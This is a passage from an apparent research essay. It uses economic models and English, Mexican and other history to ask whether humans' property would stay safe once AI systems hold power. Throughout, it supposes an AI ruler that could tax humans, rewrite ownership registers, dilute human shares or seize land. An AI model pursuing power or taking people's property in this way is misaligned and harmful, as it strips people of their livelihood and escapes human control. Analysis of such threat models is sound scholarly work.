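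Restrepo shows that once computers can do a task, wages settle at or below the value of the computing power that human work saves, because nobody will pay a worker more than it would cost to replace him. Wages don't fall to zero, because computing power used to replace workers can't do anything else at the same time. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the argument that AIs would find it worthwhile to trade with humans even if humans were like ants to them.

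In Restrepo's model, human work becomes a very small part of the economy. An economy needs more and more "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, to keep growing, but it can grow with a fixed amount of "supplementary" work, which may include hospitality. AIs eventually take part in all the bottleneck work. After that, output grows with computing power, and labour's share of income approaches zero. By the highest estimates he cites, a human brain performs about 10¹⁸ operations a second, and the world's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then supply about one part in 10²⁶ of the total computing power.

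He also explains why comparative advantage doesn't leave any essential industries to humans. In David Ricardo's theory of trade, two countries gain when each concentrates on what it makes at the lower opportunity cost. But when one country is far larger, the small one can't supply everything the large one needs, so the large country makes both goods and sets their relative price. In an AGI economy, the AIs are the large country. People can still sell their work, but only at a price that reflects how cheaply AIs could replace it.

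Wages can be a tiny share of a huge economy and still add up to a large sum. Restrepo proves that if labour and computing power are the only scarce resources, total wages are at least as high after AGI as before it. In that case, an AI that taxed wages could collect as much from people as a government does today, and it would lose that money if it left them unable to work. So the fall in labour's share doesn't by itself give an AI a reason to rob people, though it would gain by robbing them if it had a better use for something they own.

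Restrepo's proof has the same problem. If AGI made workers poorer, he reasons, some of them could set up a zone without it and produce as they did before. But they would need land and energy, and he notes that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the rest of the economy for scarce resources. He answers that the total of wages and income from land and other scarce factors would still rise, and that people own those factors just as they own their labour. A rise in the total does little to reassure a worker who owns no land, and it benefits a landowner only if he keeps his land. Restrepo's result therefore can't be evidence that he would keep it.

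In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's paper, Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue that its conclusions hold only if AI replaces materials, space and energy as well as labour. Rare earth minerals, for example, might still limit growth. They also doubt that workers would keep receiving the full value of what they add if the owners of AI companies gained overwhelming political power. If land or minerals become the main limit on growth, their price will rise as wages matter less, which could make their human owners very rich. But higher prices also make land and minerals more worth seizing, and a human who only holds the title adds nothing to what they yield.

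People would be in a stronger position if some essential physical work could not be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) adds this possibility to the model. Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement, which are easy for people, are harder for computers than logic and mathematics. If at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate, and people do it, labour can keep a constant share of income forever, which is half in Bara's numerical example. If the task is only very expensive to automate, labour's share eventually falls to zero, after about 92 years in the example.

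The 92 years shouldn't reassure anyone. Bara's example starts with AI computing capacity of 10²² operations a year, but the estimate he cites for the world's capacity is about 10²² operations a second, which is more than 31 million times as much. Starting from that estimate would shorten the 92 years to about six. His workforce of about half a million full-time workers is also unrealistically small, and a larger one would push the date back again. The useful result is the distinction between work that is impossible to automate and work that is only expensive to automate, and nobody knows whether any essential work is impossible to automate.

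A society could also reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages collapse as an economy approaches full automation, but that enough "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, could keep labour scarce and wages growing. Under AI rule, humans might still want human priests, but they would have to pay them out of their own incomes, which in the test case come from property. AI rulers would need some other reason to want human judges.

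Rising wages today are little evidence that rulers will go on needing human workers. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) proves that more automation can raise average wages even while it lowers labour's share of income, but the proof applies to an economy that still needs workers. Wages might rise for years while a ruler gets closer to being able to replace the people earning them.

### A trading game between humans and AIs

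Salib and Goldstein also hope that trade will keep the peace. They focus mainly on AIs of roughly human ability, which are strong enough to fight humans but can't be sure of winning without heavy losses. In their first game, each side either attacks the other or ignores it. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither does, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000.

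They propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because if one side broke it there might be no courts left to enforce it. But humans and AIs could make small contracts that courts can enforce, such as trading a vaccine for computing time. In the second game, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, and either side can still attack, which ends the game. After 1,667 trades, a side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking a peaceful partner.

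That calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that including it would generally mean only that more trades were needed, but this isn't always true. With a discount factor of 0.99 per trade, an endless series of trades is worth only 3/(1 − 0.99), or 300. To reach 5,000, the discount factor must be at least 0.9994 per trade. If the two sides trade once a day, that is about 0.80 a year, which is not very demanding. So the argument can still hold with discounting if trade is frequent or valuable enough.

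Two other conditions are harder to meet. First, each side must expect the other to keep the peace. Peace is only one possible outcome of the second game, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first. Salib and Goldstein think that legal rights would help by showing each side that the other intends to trade. Second, the game must have no known last round. If both sides know that human labour will lose its value in a certain year, the AIs will have no future trade to protect in the final round, so humans should expect an attack then. Humans would do better to attack in the round before, and the AIs can predict that too.

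Salib and Goldstein say that their proposal depends on human labour. AIs might at first trade with humans just for resources, since a war would destroy some of those resources, but only until the AIs have what they want. If humans have no work to sell after that, Salib and Goldstein write, AI rights no longer keep humans safe.

An AI that can take a field loses nothing by ending its lease with the human landlord, and it saves the rent. The landlord can offer the lease again every year without doing any work, but these offers don't give the AI anything it couldn't get without him. The lease would be a real gain only for an AI that had no other way to get the field.

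Salib and Goldstein have evidence that trade reduces conflict among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The second finding is more encouraging for rentiers, because the participants had a financial stake in the other side's economy rather than a need for its workers. AIs that held shares in the same companies as humans might likewise want those companies to prosper, but they could still want the humans' shares for themselves.

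### Taxes that only humans pay

Olson's ruler taxes everyone at the same rate, which protects owners who would be easy to tax more heavily. An AI ruler could easily distinguish humans from AIs, so it might not need to tax both at the same rate.

In the earlier example of workers and landowners, an autocrat who could tax land separately took all the rent. Suppose that AI businesses would produce 950 a year without tax and respond to tax as the workers did, while humans collect another 50 in rent. A single tax rate on both would raise at most 263, while taking all the human rent through a separate tax would raise the total to 287.5.

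But the ruler's gain is only about 9 per cent of its revenue. If the special tax made AI businesses nervous enough to cut their output by slightly more than 10 per cent, the ruler would lose money. If human rent were 10 out of 1,000 instead of 50, a cut of about 2 per cent would be enough. Being a small part of the economy therefore helps humans in one way, because robbing them brings in little and a small drop in output elsewhere can cancel the gain. Whether AI businesses would cut output at all depends on whether they think the ruler might do the same to them.

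Salib and Goldstein consider the reverse danger, that human governments might tax AIs so heavily that their property rights became worthless. They take some comfort from the fact that few governments tax foreign companies or immigrants at ruinous rates, even though these groups often can't vote. Such taxes would destroy the benefits of trading with them. This is true, but foreign companies can invest elsewhere and immigrants usually work. A ruler has neither of these reasons to limit taxes on humans who live off local land.

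Salib and Goldstein's example of a government that failed to protect a minority is Portugal, where the Inquisition went after rich merchants of Jewish descent. They quote the historian Pieter Emmer, who writes that victims had to surrender all their assets and that the Inquisition used the money to find more victims. Foreigners who had lent to a merchant couldn't recover the debt once he was in prison, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant, and trade suffered well beyond the persecuted group.

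Yet the damage didn't stop the Inquisition. Emmer estimates that the Church controlled about a third of Portugal's economic activity, which by Olson's reasoning should have given it a strong interest in the country's trade. But the Inquisition had considerable autonomy within the Church. It kept what it confiscated, while the losses fell on everyone else. An AI government could have the same problem if the agency that seized human property kept the proceeds and wasn't held responsible for the effect on investment.

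### States that live on oil

The nearest human equivalent of a ruler who doesn't need his subjects' output is a government that gets most of its revenue from oil. A fairly small workforce can run the wells, and the government can pay its soldiers without taxing anyone else much. Many political scientists have argued that oil therefore makes dictatorship more likely or more durable, an effect they call the political resource curse. A ruler who doesn't depend on taxpayers has less reason to bargain with them and can use the oil money to buy off his opponents or repress them.

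Haber and Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Much of the earlier evidence came from comparing oil-rich countries with others, which may differ in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo instead tracked countries over time, using data going back as far as 1800. They found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not promote dictatorship in the long run and, if anything, was associated with more democracy.

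This debate is about democracy, but a dictator may still leave property alone. Thompson's inequality also gives a reason to doubt that oil alone would make a ruler seize more. Suppose oil brings in the same amount every year whether or not the ruler robs his subjects. Adding that amount to S, T and s leaves S − s and S − T unchanged, so he needs as much patience as before. Oil may make him worry less about losing tax revenue, but if he seizes his subjects' farms and shops, he still has to find someone to do the work.

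Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the resource curse to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people largely because they profit from those people's work, and that they will lose the incentive to pay for people's education and health once AI does that work, just as some oil-rich governments have neglected their citizens. Olson's theory implies the same, since his ruler builds a road only if it adds more to his revenue than it costs.

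A government can neglect people without seizing their property. If it closes the schools, a landlord may still collect his rent and use it to hire a teacher. The argument implies that he will lose the land as well only if the replacement condition fails. AI is more dangerous to owners than oil in this respect because it could give a ruler both an income that doesn't depend on human work and the workers to run whatever he seized. In the test case, AIs serve as the soldiers, engineers and clerks, whereas an oil-rich dictator still needs humans for those jobs, many of whom own houses and have relatives with farms or shops.

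## North and Weingast on promises a ruler cannot easily break

Olson thought courts and laws could protect property better than an autocrat's self-interest because they outlast him. But an autocrat can overrule courts and rewrite laws, so we still need to know why he would accept them. North and Weingast tried to explain this for England. Its seventeenth-century kings cheated their lenders for decades, but the government that followed them borrowed more than any of those kings could have.

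### When reputation fails

Suppose a king owes his lenders 100. If he repays them, he can keep borrowing, which is worth 10 a year to him from next year on. If he defaults, nobody will lend to him again. With a discount factor of d, his future credit is worth 10d/(1 − d) today, so he gains by repaying only if d is at least 0.91. A secure king with a d of 0.95 values his credit at 190, so he repays. If the risk of losing his throne in a war then lowers his d to about 0.79, as in the earlier example, his credit is worth only 38, so he defaults.

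A ruler also needs money most during a war, so lenders who rely on his reputation are likely to lose their money then. North and Weingast conclude that very few rulers have made their promises credible by good behaviour alone. A king may also default in peacetime if he can borrow from someone else. Edward I did this when he seized the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were lending on a larger scale.

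North and Weingast think institutions supplement reputation rather than replace it. In an ordinary year, the king's wish to borrow again may be enough to make him repay. Institutions have to constrain him in the years when he has the strongest reason to break them, so a rule he can suspend in an emergency is worth little to a lender.

### How the Stuarts borrowed

The Stuart kings, who came to the English throne in 1603, were supposed to fund the government mainly from their own lands and customs duties, but this income wasn't enough. In 1617 the Crown took in about £450,000 and spent £486,000. The kings covered the gaps by selling land, which left them with less income the following year. Parliament could vote them taxes, but it wanted limits on their power in return, which the kings refused.

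The Stuart kings turned to forced loans. In 1617 James I raised nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. When the year was up he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8 per cent in 1624, and the lenders got their money back only in 1628. When Charles I demanded another loan in 1626, his officials jailed leading refusers or conscripted them for service abroad.

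The Crown also sold monopolies in trades that other people already practised, which could wipe out the value of their businesses. Parliament banned these monopolies in 1624 and the ordinary courts had ruled against them, but the king could get around both. He could move a dispute to the Star Chamber, a royal court that had the final say, and he could dismiss judges who displeased him, as happened to two chief justices.

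Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, and its supporters beheaded Charles I after a civil war. The monarchy returned in 1660 with the same money problems. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt, an episode known as the Stop of the Exchequer. He converted the creditors' short-term notes into long-term loans, and much of the interest was still unpaid in 1688.

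### The bargain after 1688

That year William of Orange, the political leader of the Dutch Republic, invaded England with the support of much of its elite, and James II lost his throne. Parliament gave the crown to William and his wife Mary, but on new terms. The Crown could no longer raise taxes without Parliament, which also gained the right to audit government spending. Judges, whom the king had been able to dismiss at will, now kept their posts unless a court convicted them of a crime or both houses of Parliament voted to remove them.

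Parliament also began passing a new tax with each new long-term loan to pay the interest, so the king could not decide each year whether the lenders would get paid. In 1694 the subscribers to one large loan formed the Bank of England, which managed the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government had stopped paying interest to the Bank, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments at once, so a king who defaulted on his old loans would have damaged the institution from which he hoped to borrow next.

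None of this would have bound William if he had preferred to ignore it. North and Weingast give two reasons why he did not. Parliament's supporters had overthrown two kings within living memory, so he had to take the threat of removal seriously. Parliament also agreed to vote him enough taxes, which removed his main motive for stealing and allowed him to fight a major war against France. He raised more money by keeping the bargain than James I ever had by threatening lenders.

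Parliament could have abused its power over property as the king had. North and Weingast say that its motives were no better than his, and they explain its restraint by the number of people who had to agree. Only the Crown could propose spending, only the Commons could grant the money, and the Lords had to assent. A group that wanted to enrich itself at public expense needed all three, and might still lose in court. The Crown also no longer had an administration that could enforce detailed control of the economy, and many interests would have opposed building a new one. The Whigs, the commercially minded party that dominated the settlement, did not want officials interfering in their supporters' businesses.

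The results were dramatic:

| Year | Government spending (£ million) | Government debt (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 |
| 1714 | 6.2 | 36.2 |
| 1750 | 7.2 | 78.0 |

The government's debt rose from between 2 and 3 per cent of national income in 1688 to about 40 per cent nine years later. Yet the interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of that decade, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s. A borrower who asks for much more money normally has to pay a higher rate, so North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to see the government as a much safer risk. Prices were no higher in 1750 than in 1688, so the government was not repaying its lenders in devalued money.

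### Did 1688 make property safer?

North and Weingast claimed that the Revolution made private property in general more secure, not only loans to the government. Gregory Clark tested this claim in 1996. Suppose a field yields 5 a year and safe investments pay 5 per cent. A buyer who is sure of keeping the field will pay 100 for it. If he thinks the king has a one-in-twenty chance of seizing it each year, he will pay only about 50, so the field will return about 10 per cent on his money. If the Revolution made property much safer, returns should have fallen. Clark examined returns on land, houses, tithes and private bonds that charities held between 1540 and 1837, and found no such fall. He concluded that English property had been secure since at least 1600.

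The political scientist Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that charities were probably low on any king's list of targets. He looks instead at the right to build a turnpike road or improve a river, which an investor had to get from the Crown or Parliament. Before 1688 the Crown could ruin such an investor by selling a rival the same right. According to figures Cox takes from Dan Bogart, completed investment in roads and rivers averaged £5,000 between 1660 and 1688 and £11,600 between 1689 and 1749.

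But Cox accepts that the Revolution had little effect on ordinary property. The historian Steven Pincus and the political scientist James Robinson largely agree in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, but add that property might have become much less secure if James II had built an absolute monarchy. Hodgson (2016), in *1688 and all that*, argues that wealthy landowners had enjoyed fairly secure rights since the thirteenth century. In his view the obstacle to capitalism was a set of legal arrangements, called entails and strict settlements, that protected the heir to an estate so well that the living owner could seldom sell or mortgage it.

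Some property became less secure because Parliament now met every year. Hodgson cites Julian Hoppit's count of more than 5,200 acts on landed property between 1750 and 1830, which affected up to 6.8 million acres, about a fifth of England. Many of these acts enclosed common land, where villagers had shared rights to pasture, water or wood. Many people affected received compensation, but many villagers disputed the terms. Only about one man in ten could vote, so few villagers had any say in choosing Parliament.

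The English evidence is therefore much stronger for people who lent to the government than for people who owned land. The government had a reason to repay lenders because it wanted to borrow from them again. Landowners were already fairly safe before the settlement of 1689, so the settlement can't explain their security. And a parliament of property owners gave villagers little protection for the kind of property its members didn't hold.

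### Interest rates and parties

The evidence on lending is also disputed. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that Britain could not borrow as cheaply as the best continental borrowers until about 1730, or forty years after the Revolution. They concluded that adopting institutions that protect investors does not quickly lower a country's borrowing costs.

Cox, like Pincus and Robinson, answers that interest rates are a poor measure of trust. A lender who distrusts a king can charge him more, but a higher rate gives the king more to gain by defaulting, so it is safer to lend him less, for a shorter time, or not at all. The Stuarts got no voluntary long-term loans at any rate, so there is no earlier rate to compare with the 14 per cent of the 1690s. On this view, the amount people were willing to lend is better evidence.

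This is a good reply, but it means North and Weingast can no longer use falling interest rates as evidence, and they had relied on those as well as on rising debt. Rising debt is not conclusive either. Cox reports that annual tax receipts averaged £1.53 million between 1665 and 1685, more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. A government with three times the revenue can carry more debt even if its promises are no more reliable than before. Cox would say that the growth in revenue can't be separated from the reliability of the promises, since Parliament voted those taxes only because it had gained control over how the king spent the money.

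David Stasavage attributes the improvement in Britain's credit to party politics. Many government creditors were Whigs, and their loans became safest once the Whigs held a stable majority, as they did for decades after 1714. Events in 1710 support his explanation. When the rival Tory party, which was closer to the landed gentry, took office that year, Whig financiers refused to lend to the new government and set off an international financial crisis. The vetoes, the courts and the Bank were still in place, but the financiers evidently did not think they were enough to protect their loans.

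Party control is only part of the explanation, though. The debt had already reached £36.2 million by 1714, and governments had changed hands several times as it grew. It seems likely that the constitution made large loans possible and that Whig dominance later helped make them cheap. Lenders therefore had reason to consider both whether a veto existed and who held it.

### What actually restrained the king?

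Pincus and Robinson doubt that new laws restrained William at all. A fourteenth-century statute had already called for yearly parliaments. Parliament had supervised royal spending in the 1620s, 1640s and 1660s, and had abolished the Star Chamber long before. They also call the threat of removal "too blunt a tool" to explain the change. The settlement did not say how badly a king had to behave before his subjects should revolt, or how Parliament could assemble if he failed to call it. William vetoed bills and suspended sessions of Parliament without provoking a revolt. The threat was not new either, and Charles I's sons had behaved badly despite their father's execution.

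Pincus and Robinson think the change was in de facto power, which comes from wealth, arms or the ability to act together, rather than in de jure power, which comes from law. Trade had enriched merchants and manufacturers before 1688, and many of them were Whigs. William wanted to fight France, and only the Whigs were willing to pay for a war on the scale he wanted. He gave up the hearth tax, which had brought James II £200,000 a year, because the Whigs disliked it. They admit, however, that much more research is still needed on what made the new arrangement self-enforcing.

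Cox does find an important new rule. Parliament had often granted a new king his customs revenue for life, but it gave William the customs for six months, then for another six, then for one year and then for four. To measure how much this mattered, let T be the revenue that will lapse in n years unless Parliament renews it, P the king's permanent revenue and r the yearly rate at which he discounts the future. Parliament's threat to let the revenue lapse is then worth

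T/(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ (P + T)

as a share of his income. With r at 10 per cent, Cox puts this share at 7 per cent under James II and 69 per cent under William and Mary. Parliament could now punish a king by letting a tax expire, which was far easier than overthrowing him. Since a sudden loss of revenue might also lose the war, it came to use the threat to force out ministers whose policies it disliked.

Parliament also limited the king's military power through the Mutiny Act of 1689, which let him keep a standing army for only one year at a time. Hodgson notes that Parliament passed a new act every year until 1879. A king who had a loyal army and didn't need Parliament's money could have ignored its statutes, and North and Weingast think the opposition to the early Stuarts would probably have failed if those kings had had a standing army.

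North and Weingast thought Parliament could veto a default, but Cox points out that it could not if the tax set aside for a loan brought in too little. New taxes then needed the consent of both king and Parliament, so either could cause a default by refusing. Parliament instead gained a veto over new borrowing. It authorised loans worth about 5 per cent of the Crown's yearly income under James II and 75 per cent in the first years of William and Mary. The figure was still 46 per cent in 1699 and 1700, when the country was at peace.

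This veto also protected people who had already lent. Cox argues in a later book chapter, *Sovereign credibility and public revenue*, that a ruler can keep a promise to the letter and still make it worthless. James I sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number. He then sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. The buyers kept their titles, but most of the value was gone. Cox concludes that a commitment is only as strong as the weakest of the legal constraints on the ruler, because the ruler will look for any remaining way to evade it.

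Human shareholders in the test case could lose out as the baronets did. Suppose they own 50 of a company's 100 shares, and the AI government lets the company give 900 new shares to AIs. The humans keep their 50 shares, but they now own only 5 per cent of the company. A constitution that banned only the seizure of shares would not protect them.

### Would an AI ruler need human lenders?

England's kings had to bargain because other people had money that was hard to take by force. North and Weingast quote a historian's description of men who kept their coin locked in safes or buried in their orchards. In the test case, human wealth consists of land, which nobody can hide, and shares and bonds recorded in registers that AIs keep. An AI ruler could take a human's savings by altering the register.

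An AI ruler might not want human savings anyway. William III needed money to pay for food, ships and soldiers. An AI ruler at war would need chips, energy and machines, which other AIs would produce. Human savings would help it only if those AIs insisted on payment, and even then it could give them IOUs instead of borrowing from humans.

That would give the ruler a reason to be trustworthy, at least towards AIs. But an AI fighting for survival, or expecting a newer model to replace it, would discount the future as heavily as the Stuarts did in wartime. Other AIs would know this and refuse to lend on its reputation alone. It might then accept limits on its own power, as William did, because lenders will lend more to a borrower who can't cheat them.

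Being free to sell their bonds could give human bondholders some protection against a ruler that planned to repay AIs and default on humans. They could sell the bonds to AIs before the repayment date, and the ruler would then have to pay in full or cheat the AIs as well. The ruler could get around this by refusing to pay on any bond that a human had owned on a certain date. But AI investors would then worry that a bond they bought might be void because of who had owned it before, and they would pay less for all of the ruler's bonds.

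This protection works only if the ruler wants to sell more bonds and AI investors see a rule against former human owners as a danger to themselves. It does not help a human who owns a field, because seizing the field would not make the ruler's bonds harder to resell. The seizure might still make lenders wonder what the ruler would do next.

### Vetoes and courts run by AIs

Humans might keep a parliament under AI rule, with a formal right to reject any law that affected their property. If they paid 5 per cent of the ruler's revenue and could stop paying after a year, their threat to stop would be worth about 4.5 per cent of its income by Cox's measure, discounted at 10 per cent. Parliament's threat against James II was worth 7 per cent, and he got through 1686 and 1687 without asking it for a new grant. The 4.5 per cent figure is generous, because it assumes that the AIs who collected the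 taxes would let humans stop paying.

A parliament of AIs could have a much stronger veto, since its members would control most of what the ruler needed. The members of the English Parliament restrained the king because they had their own interests and could withhold something he wanted. AIs whose goals differed from the ruler's could do the same. But if the ruler and the legislators were copies of one system with the same goals, the ruler would get every consent it needed, even if the law required three separate ones.

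Whether such a parliament would protect humans depends on what its members owned. AIs that held shares under the same company law as humans would have good reason to block a bill that let the government take anyone's shares. They would have much less reason to block a bill that applied only to humans, just as English landowners saw little harm in enclosing the villagers' commons. More vetoes would not necessarily help, as the model by Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin shows.

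An AI judge would need more than the job security English judges had after 1688. That protection worked because the king had mainly controlled judges by threatening their jobs. A ruler could leave an AI judge in office but retrain it to give different verdicts, or cut its computing power until it could hear only a few cases a year. For an AI judge to be as independent as the English ones, someone other than the ruler would have to control its training, its hardware and the choice of its successor. AIs may have technical means of making such arrangements hard to undo, but Cox's weakest link applies to them too.

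If those conditions held, an AI court would be a real constraint and could be better than a human one. It might be immune to bribery and decide a small landowner's case as carefully as a large company's. But an independent court applies the law it is given, so even an honest judge would enforce a valid law transferring human land to AIs. Human judges would protect landowners no better unless the AI police obeyed them.

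### Who could remove an AI ruler?

Removing James II took a Dutch fleet of 500 ships and some 20,000 soldiers, as well as English supporters. The humans in the test case have no army and no prospect of raising one among themselves. If a single AI held all the power, nobody could remove it, and its courts and parliament would last only as long as it found them useful.

If several AIs shared power, they might be able to remove one that broke the rules. They could also copy the Mutiny Act by building the AIs that served as police and soldiers to obey the ruler only if a legislature renewed its authority each year. A ruler that tried to govern alone would then lose its forces. Pincus and Robinson's objection would still apply, because the other AIs would need to agree on which offences justified acting. They might well agree that robbing an AI did. To protect human owners, they would have to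 treat robbing a human as the same offence, even though no human could help them punish it.

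## Limited-access orders and property rights for members only

William III had to bargain because other people in England controlled things he needed. North, Wallis and Weingast, in *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), argue that nearly every ruler has to bargain for the same reason. They object to theories, such as Olson's, that start with a single ruler who holds all the force. A king can't fight all his barons by himself, so he is only as powerful as the coalition that supports him. Its members often have their own weapons and followers, and each member's biggest danger is the other members. North and colleagues therefore begin by asking how powerful people can stop fighting one another.

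They argue that powerful people keep the peace when they would lose too much by fighting. A dominant coalition, meaning the individuals and organisations whose agreement keeps the peace, reserves the best land, trades and offices for its members. Each member gets a rent, which is income above the minimum needed to keep a person or asset in its present use. Someone who would do a job for $10 an hour and gets $15 has a rent of $5 an hour.

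North and colleagues call a society that works like this a limited-access order. They also call it a "natural state", because almost every large society of the past ten thousand years has taken this form. In an open-access order, any citizen can start a company or a political party on the same terms as anyone else. By their count, only about 25 countries, with 15 per cent of the world's population, were open-access orders when they wrote.

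### How privileges keep the peace

Suppose two captains with private armies have divided a valley. In peace, each gets 30 a year from his land and 20 from the salt trade in his half, which he reserves for merchants who pay him. If they fought, the winner would get all the land, worth 60 a year, but most of the merchants would leave, so the salt trade would bring him only 10. The loser would get nothing. Fighting would also cost each captain the equivalent of 5 a year. A captain with an even chance of winning expects 0.5 × 70 − 5, or 30, from fighting, and he gets 50 from peace. In general, he keeps the peace if

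r ≥ pW − c,

where r is his yearly income in peace, p is his chance of winning, W is the winner's yearly income and c is the cost of fighting.

Now suppose the captains let anyone sell salt. Competition lowers the price until the captains earn nothing from the trade, in peace or after a war.

| | Salt trade reserved | Salt trade open |
|---|---|---|
| Each captain's income in peace | 50 | 30 |
| Winner's income after a war | 70 | 60 |
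| Expected income from fighting at even odds | 30 | 25 |
| Chance of winning above which a captain attacks | 79% | 58% |

Cheaper salt is good for everyone else in the valley, but it makes war more likely. North, Wallis and colleagues (2007) conclude in *Limited Access Orders in the Developing World* that such a society can keep its rents stable only by limiting access and competition. This makes privileges hard to abolish, even when they impoverish most people.

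The captains also have to renegotiate whenever one of them grows stronger. If the first captain buys better guns and his chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, he expects 51 from fighting, so a share of 50 no longer satisfies him. The second captain expects only 9, so he would rather give up some land than fight. A new division can keep the peace if they agree on who is stronger. But if each thinks he has an 80 per cent chance, each wants at least 51, and the valley yields only 100. North and colleagues expect violence when armed groups misjudge one another in this way.

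A peaceful renegotiation can still harm people who aren't part of it. Suppose a widow in the valley owns a farm that yields 5 a year. The captains can satisfy the stronger of the two by giving him her farm, and neither gives up anything of his own. Her farm was safe while they were evenly matched, and she loses it because of a change that had nothing to do with her. Owners outside a coalition therefore have reason to fear a shift of power inside it, even one that doesn't lead to war.

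### Patrons and clients

The widow would be safer if one of the captains counted her as his client. North and colleagues point out that ordinary people in limited-access orders usually get some protection from a patron. He defends them against other patrons' followers, and they give him crops, rent or loyalty. He has reason to keep this bargain as long as what he expects to receive from them is worth more to him than what he uses to defend them. If he cheats them, he may also lose his place in the coalition, which depends partly on the followers he can bring to it.

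This protection is personal. What a client can keep depends on who his patron is, and his rights may end when that patron dies or quarrels with the king. The law may also openly rank people. Under the Salic law of the early Franks, the penalty was 15 solidi (gold coins) for stealing a castrated pig and 600 for killing a count.

### Fragile, basic and mature orders

Limited-access orders differ in how well they support organisations. In a fragile order, the coalition can barely hold together. Its bargains depend on particular people, and a bad harvest or a death can upset those bargains. North and colleagues gave Haiti, Somalia and Afghanistan as examples in 2009. A member of such a coalition can't safely invest in an organisation that needs years of peace to pay off.

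A basic order has more lasting rules for running the state, such as how to choose the next leader or divide the spoils of a conquest. The Roman Republic replaced its king with two consuls who served for a year, which gave its leading families a regular way to pass on power. But only organisations with close ties to the state can expect to last, so a rich man who wants to do something complicated has to do it through the state.

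In a mature order, the law also supports organisations outside the state's direct control, such as companies and towns. These organisations make their members richer and can make trouble for a government that breaks its promises, so their members' property is safer. A mature order can still decay into a basic one, as Germany's did when the Nazis forced independent organisations under the state's control.

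### From privileges to rights

A duke's privilege is personal if he has it because of who he is, whereas an impersonal right belongs to everyone in a defined class on the same terms. North and colleagues trace the change from personal privileges to impersonal rights in English land law. In 1100, Henry I promised that his tenants' heirs could inherit their land after a fair payment. Turning such promises into a single set of rules for all elite landowners took more than five centuries, ending with the Tenures Abolition Act of 1660. In the meantime, powerful lords had an advantage in court and sometimes fought each other over land. North and colleagues call the Wars of the Roses the largest of these land wars.

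Once landowners held the same right, they had a common interest in defending it, because a judgment against one of them set a precedent for the rest. An impersonal right treats everyone in a class alike, but the class can be small. This right belonged to freeholders, and copyholders, who held land under the customs of a manor, did not have the same political rights.

North and colleagues identify three "doorstep conditions" that let members of a coalition deal with one another impersonally. One is the rule of law for elites, which requires courts to apply the rules to members without bias. The rules may still favour members over everyone else.

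Organisations must also be able to outlive their members. A partnership ends when a partner dies or leaves, while a corporation carries on with new people. The state must be able to do this too, because a charter is worth little if the next king can ignore it. Rome never managed this, since an emperor could dissolve any organisation he liked. Medieval lawyers made some progress by separating the king's person from his office. They held that certain lands belonged to the office, so he could not sell them without the consent of a body that would also outlive its members. When Edward IV tried to treat the Duchy of Lancaster as his own property, Parliament turned it into a corporation that he controlled only as king.

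The hardest condition to meet is consolidated control of the military. As long as rival members have their own soldiers, a merchant needs an armed ally in case fighting breaks out, and dealing with people on the other side is risky. Putting all the soldiers under one organisation removes this risk. But if one faction captures all the weapons, the result will probably be a tyranny, because nobody else has reason to believe its promises. The unarmed members need another way to discipline the army, such as controlling its money and deciding when it goes to war, while the generals decide how to fight.

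Britain, France and the United States seem to have met these conditions by the late eighteenth century. Britain and the United States then became open-access orders between 1800 and 1850, and France did so by 1880. North and colleagues argue that elites first turned their privileges into rights to protect themselves from one another, and then sometimes found it profitable to extend those rights to more people. Nothing guarantees this second step. Athens, republican Rome and the city-states of Renaissance Italy seem to have met the same conditions without ever becoming open-access orders.

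### Selective property rights in Mexico

An economy can grow even if only some owners' property is secure. Porfirio Díaz, who ruled Mexico as a dictator from 1876 to 1911, protected property selectively. Haber, Razo and Maurer describe property rights under his system as a private good, which the government supplied to chosen owners, rather than a public good available to everyone.

Díaz could have broken his promise to a favoured owner as easily as any other promise. According to Haber, Razo and Maurer, such a promise becomes credible when the owner shares his profits with a third party who can hurt the government, such as a general or a powerful politician. That person then loses money if the government robs the owner, which gives the owner more protection than his title deed alone.

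The arrangement faced a severe test after Díaz fell. Mexico went through revolutions, civil wars, assassinations and coups between 1911 and 1929, yet *The Politics of Property Rights* shows that its economy kept growing. The favoured owners did not need a stable government as long as each new one needed revenue from their firms or support from their powerful partners, because it then had reason to keep its predecessor's promises.

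Some of the growth may have had other causes, such as foreign demand for Mexican oil. But Mexico shows that investment can be high even when property in general is not secure. An investor needs to know only that his own property is safe, and he may invest more if the government is ruining his competitors. Selective protection is also incomplete for the people it favours. North and colleagues, citing later work by Haber and others, report that even powerful Mexican bank owners could not get courts to enforce land rights well enough to support mortgage lending.

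### Why a ruler needs supporters who can remove him

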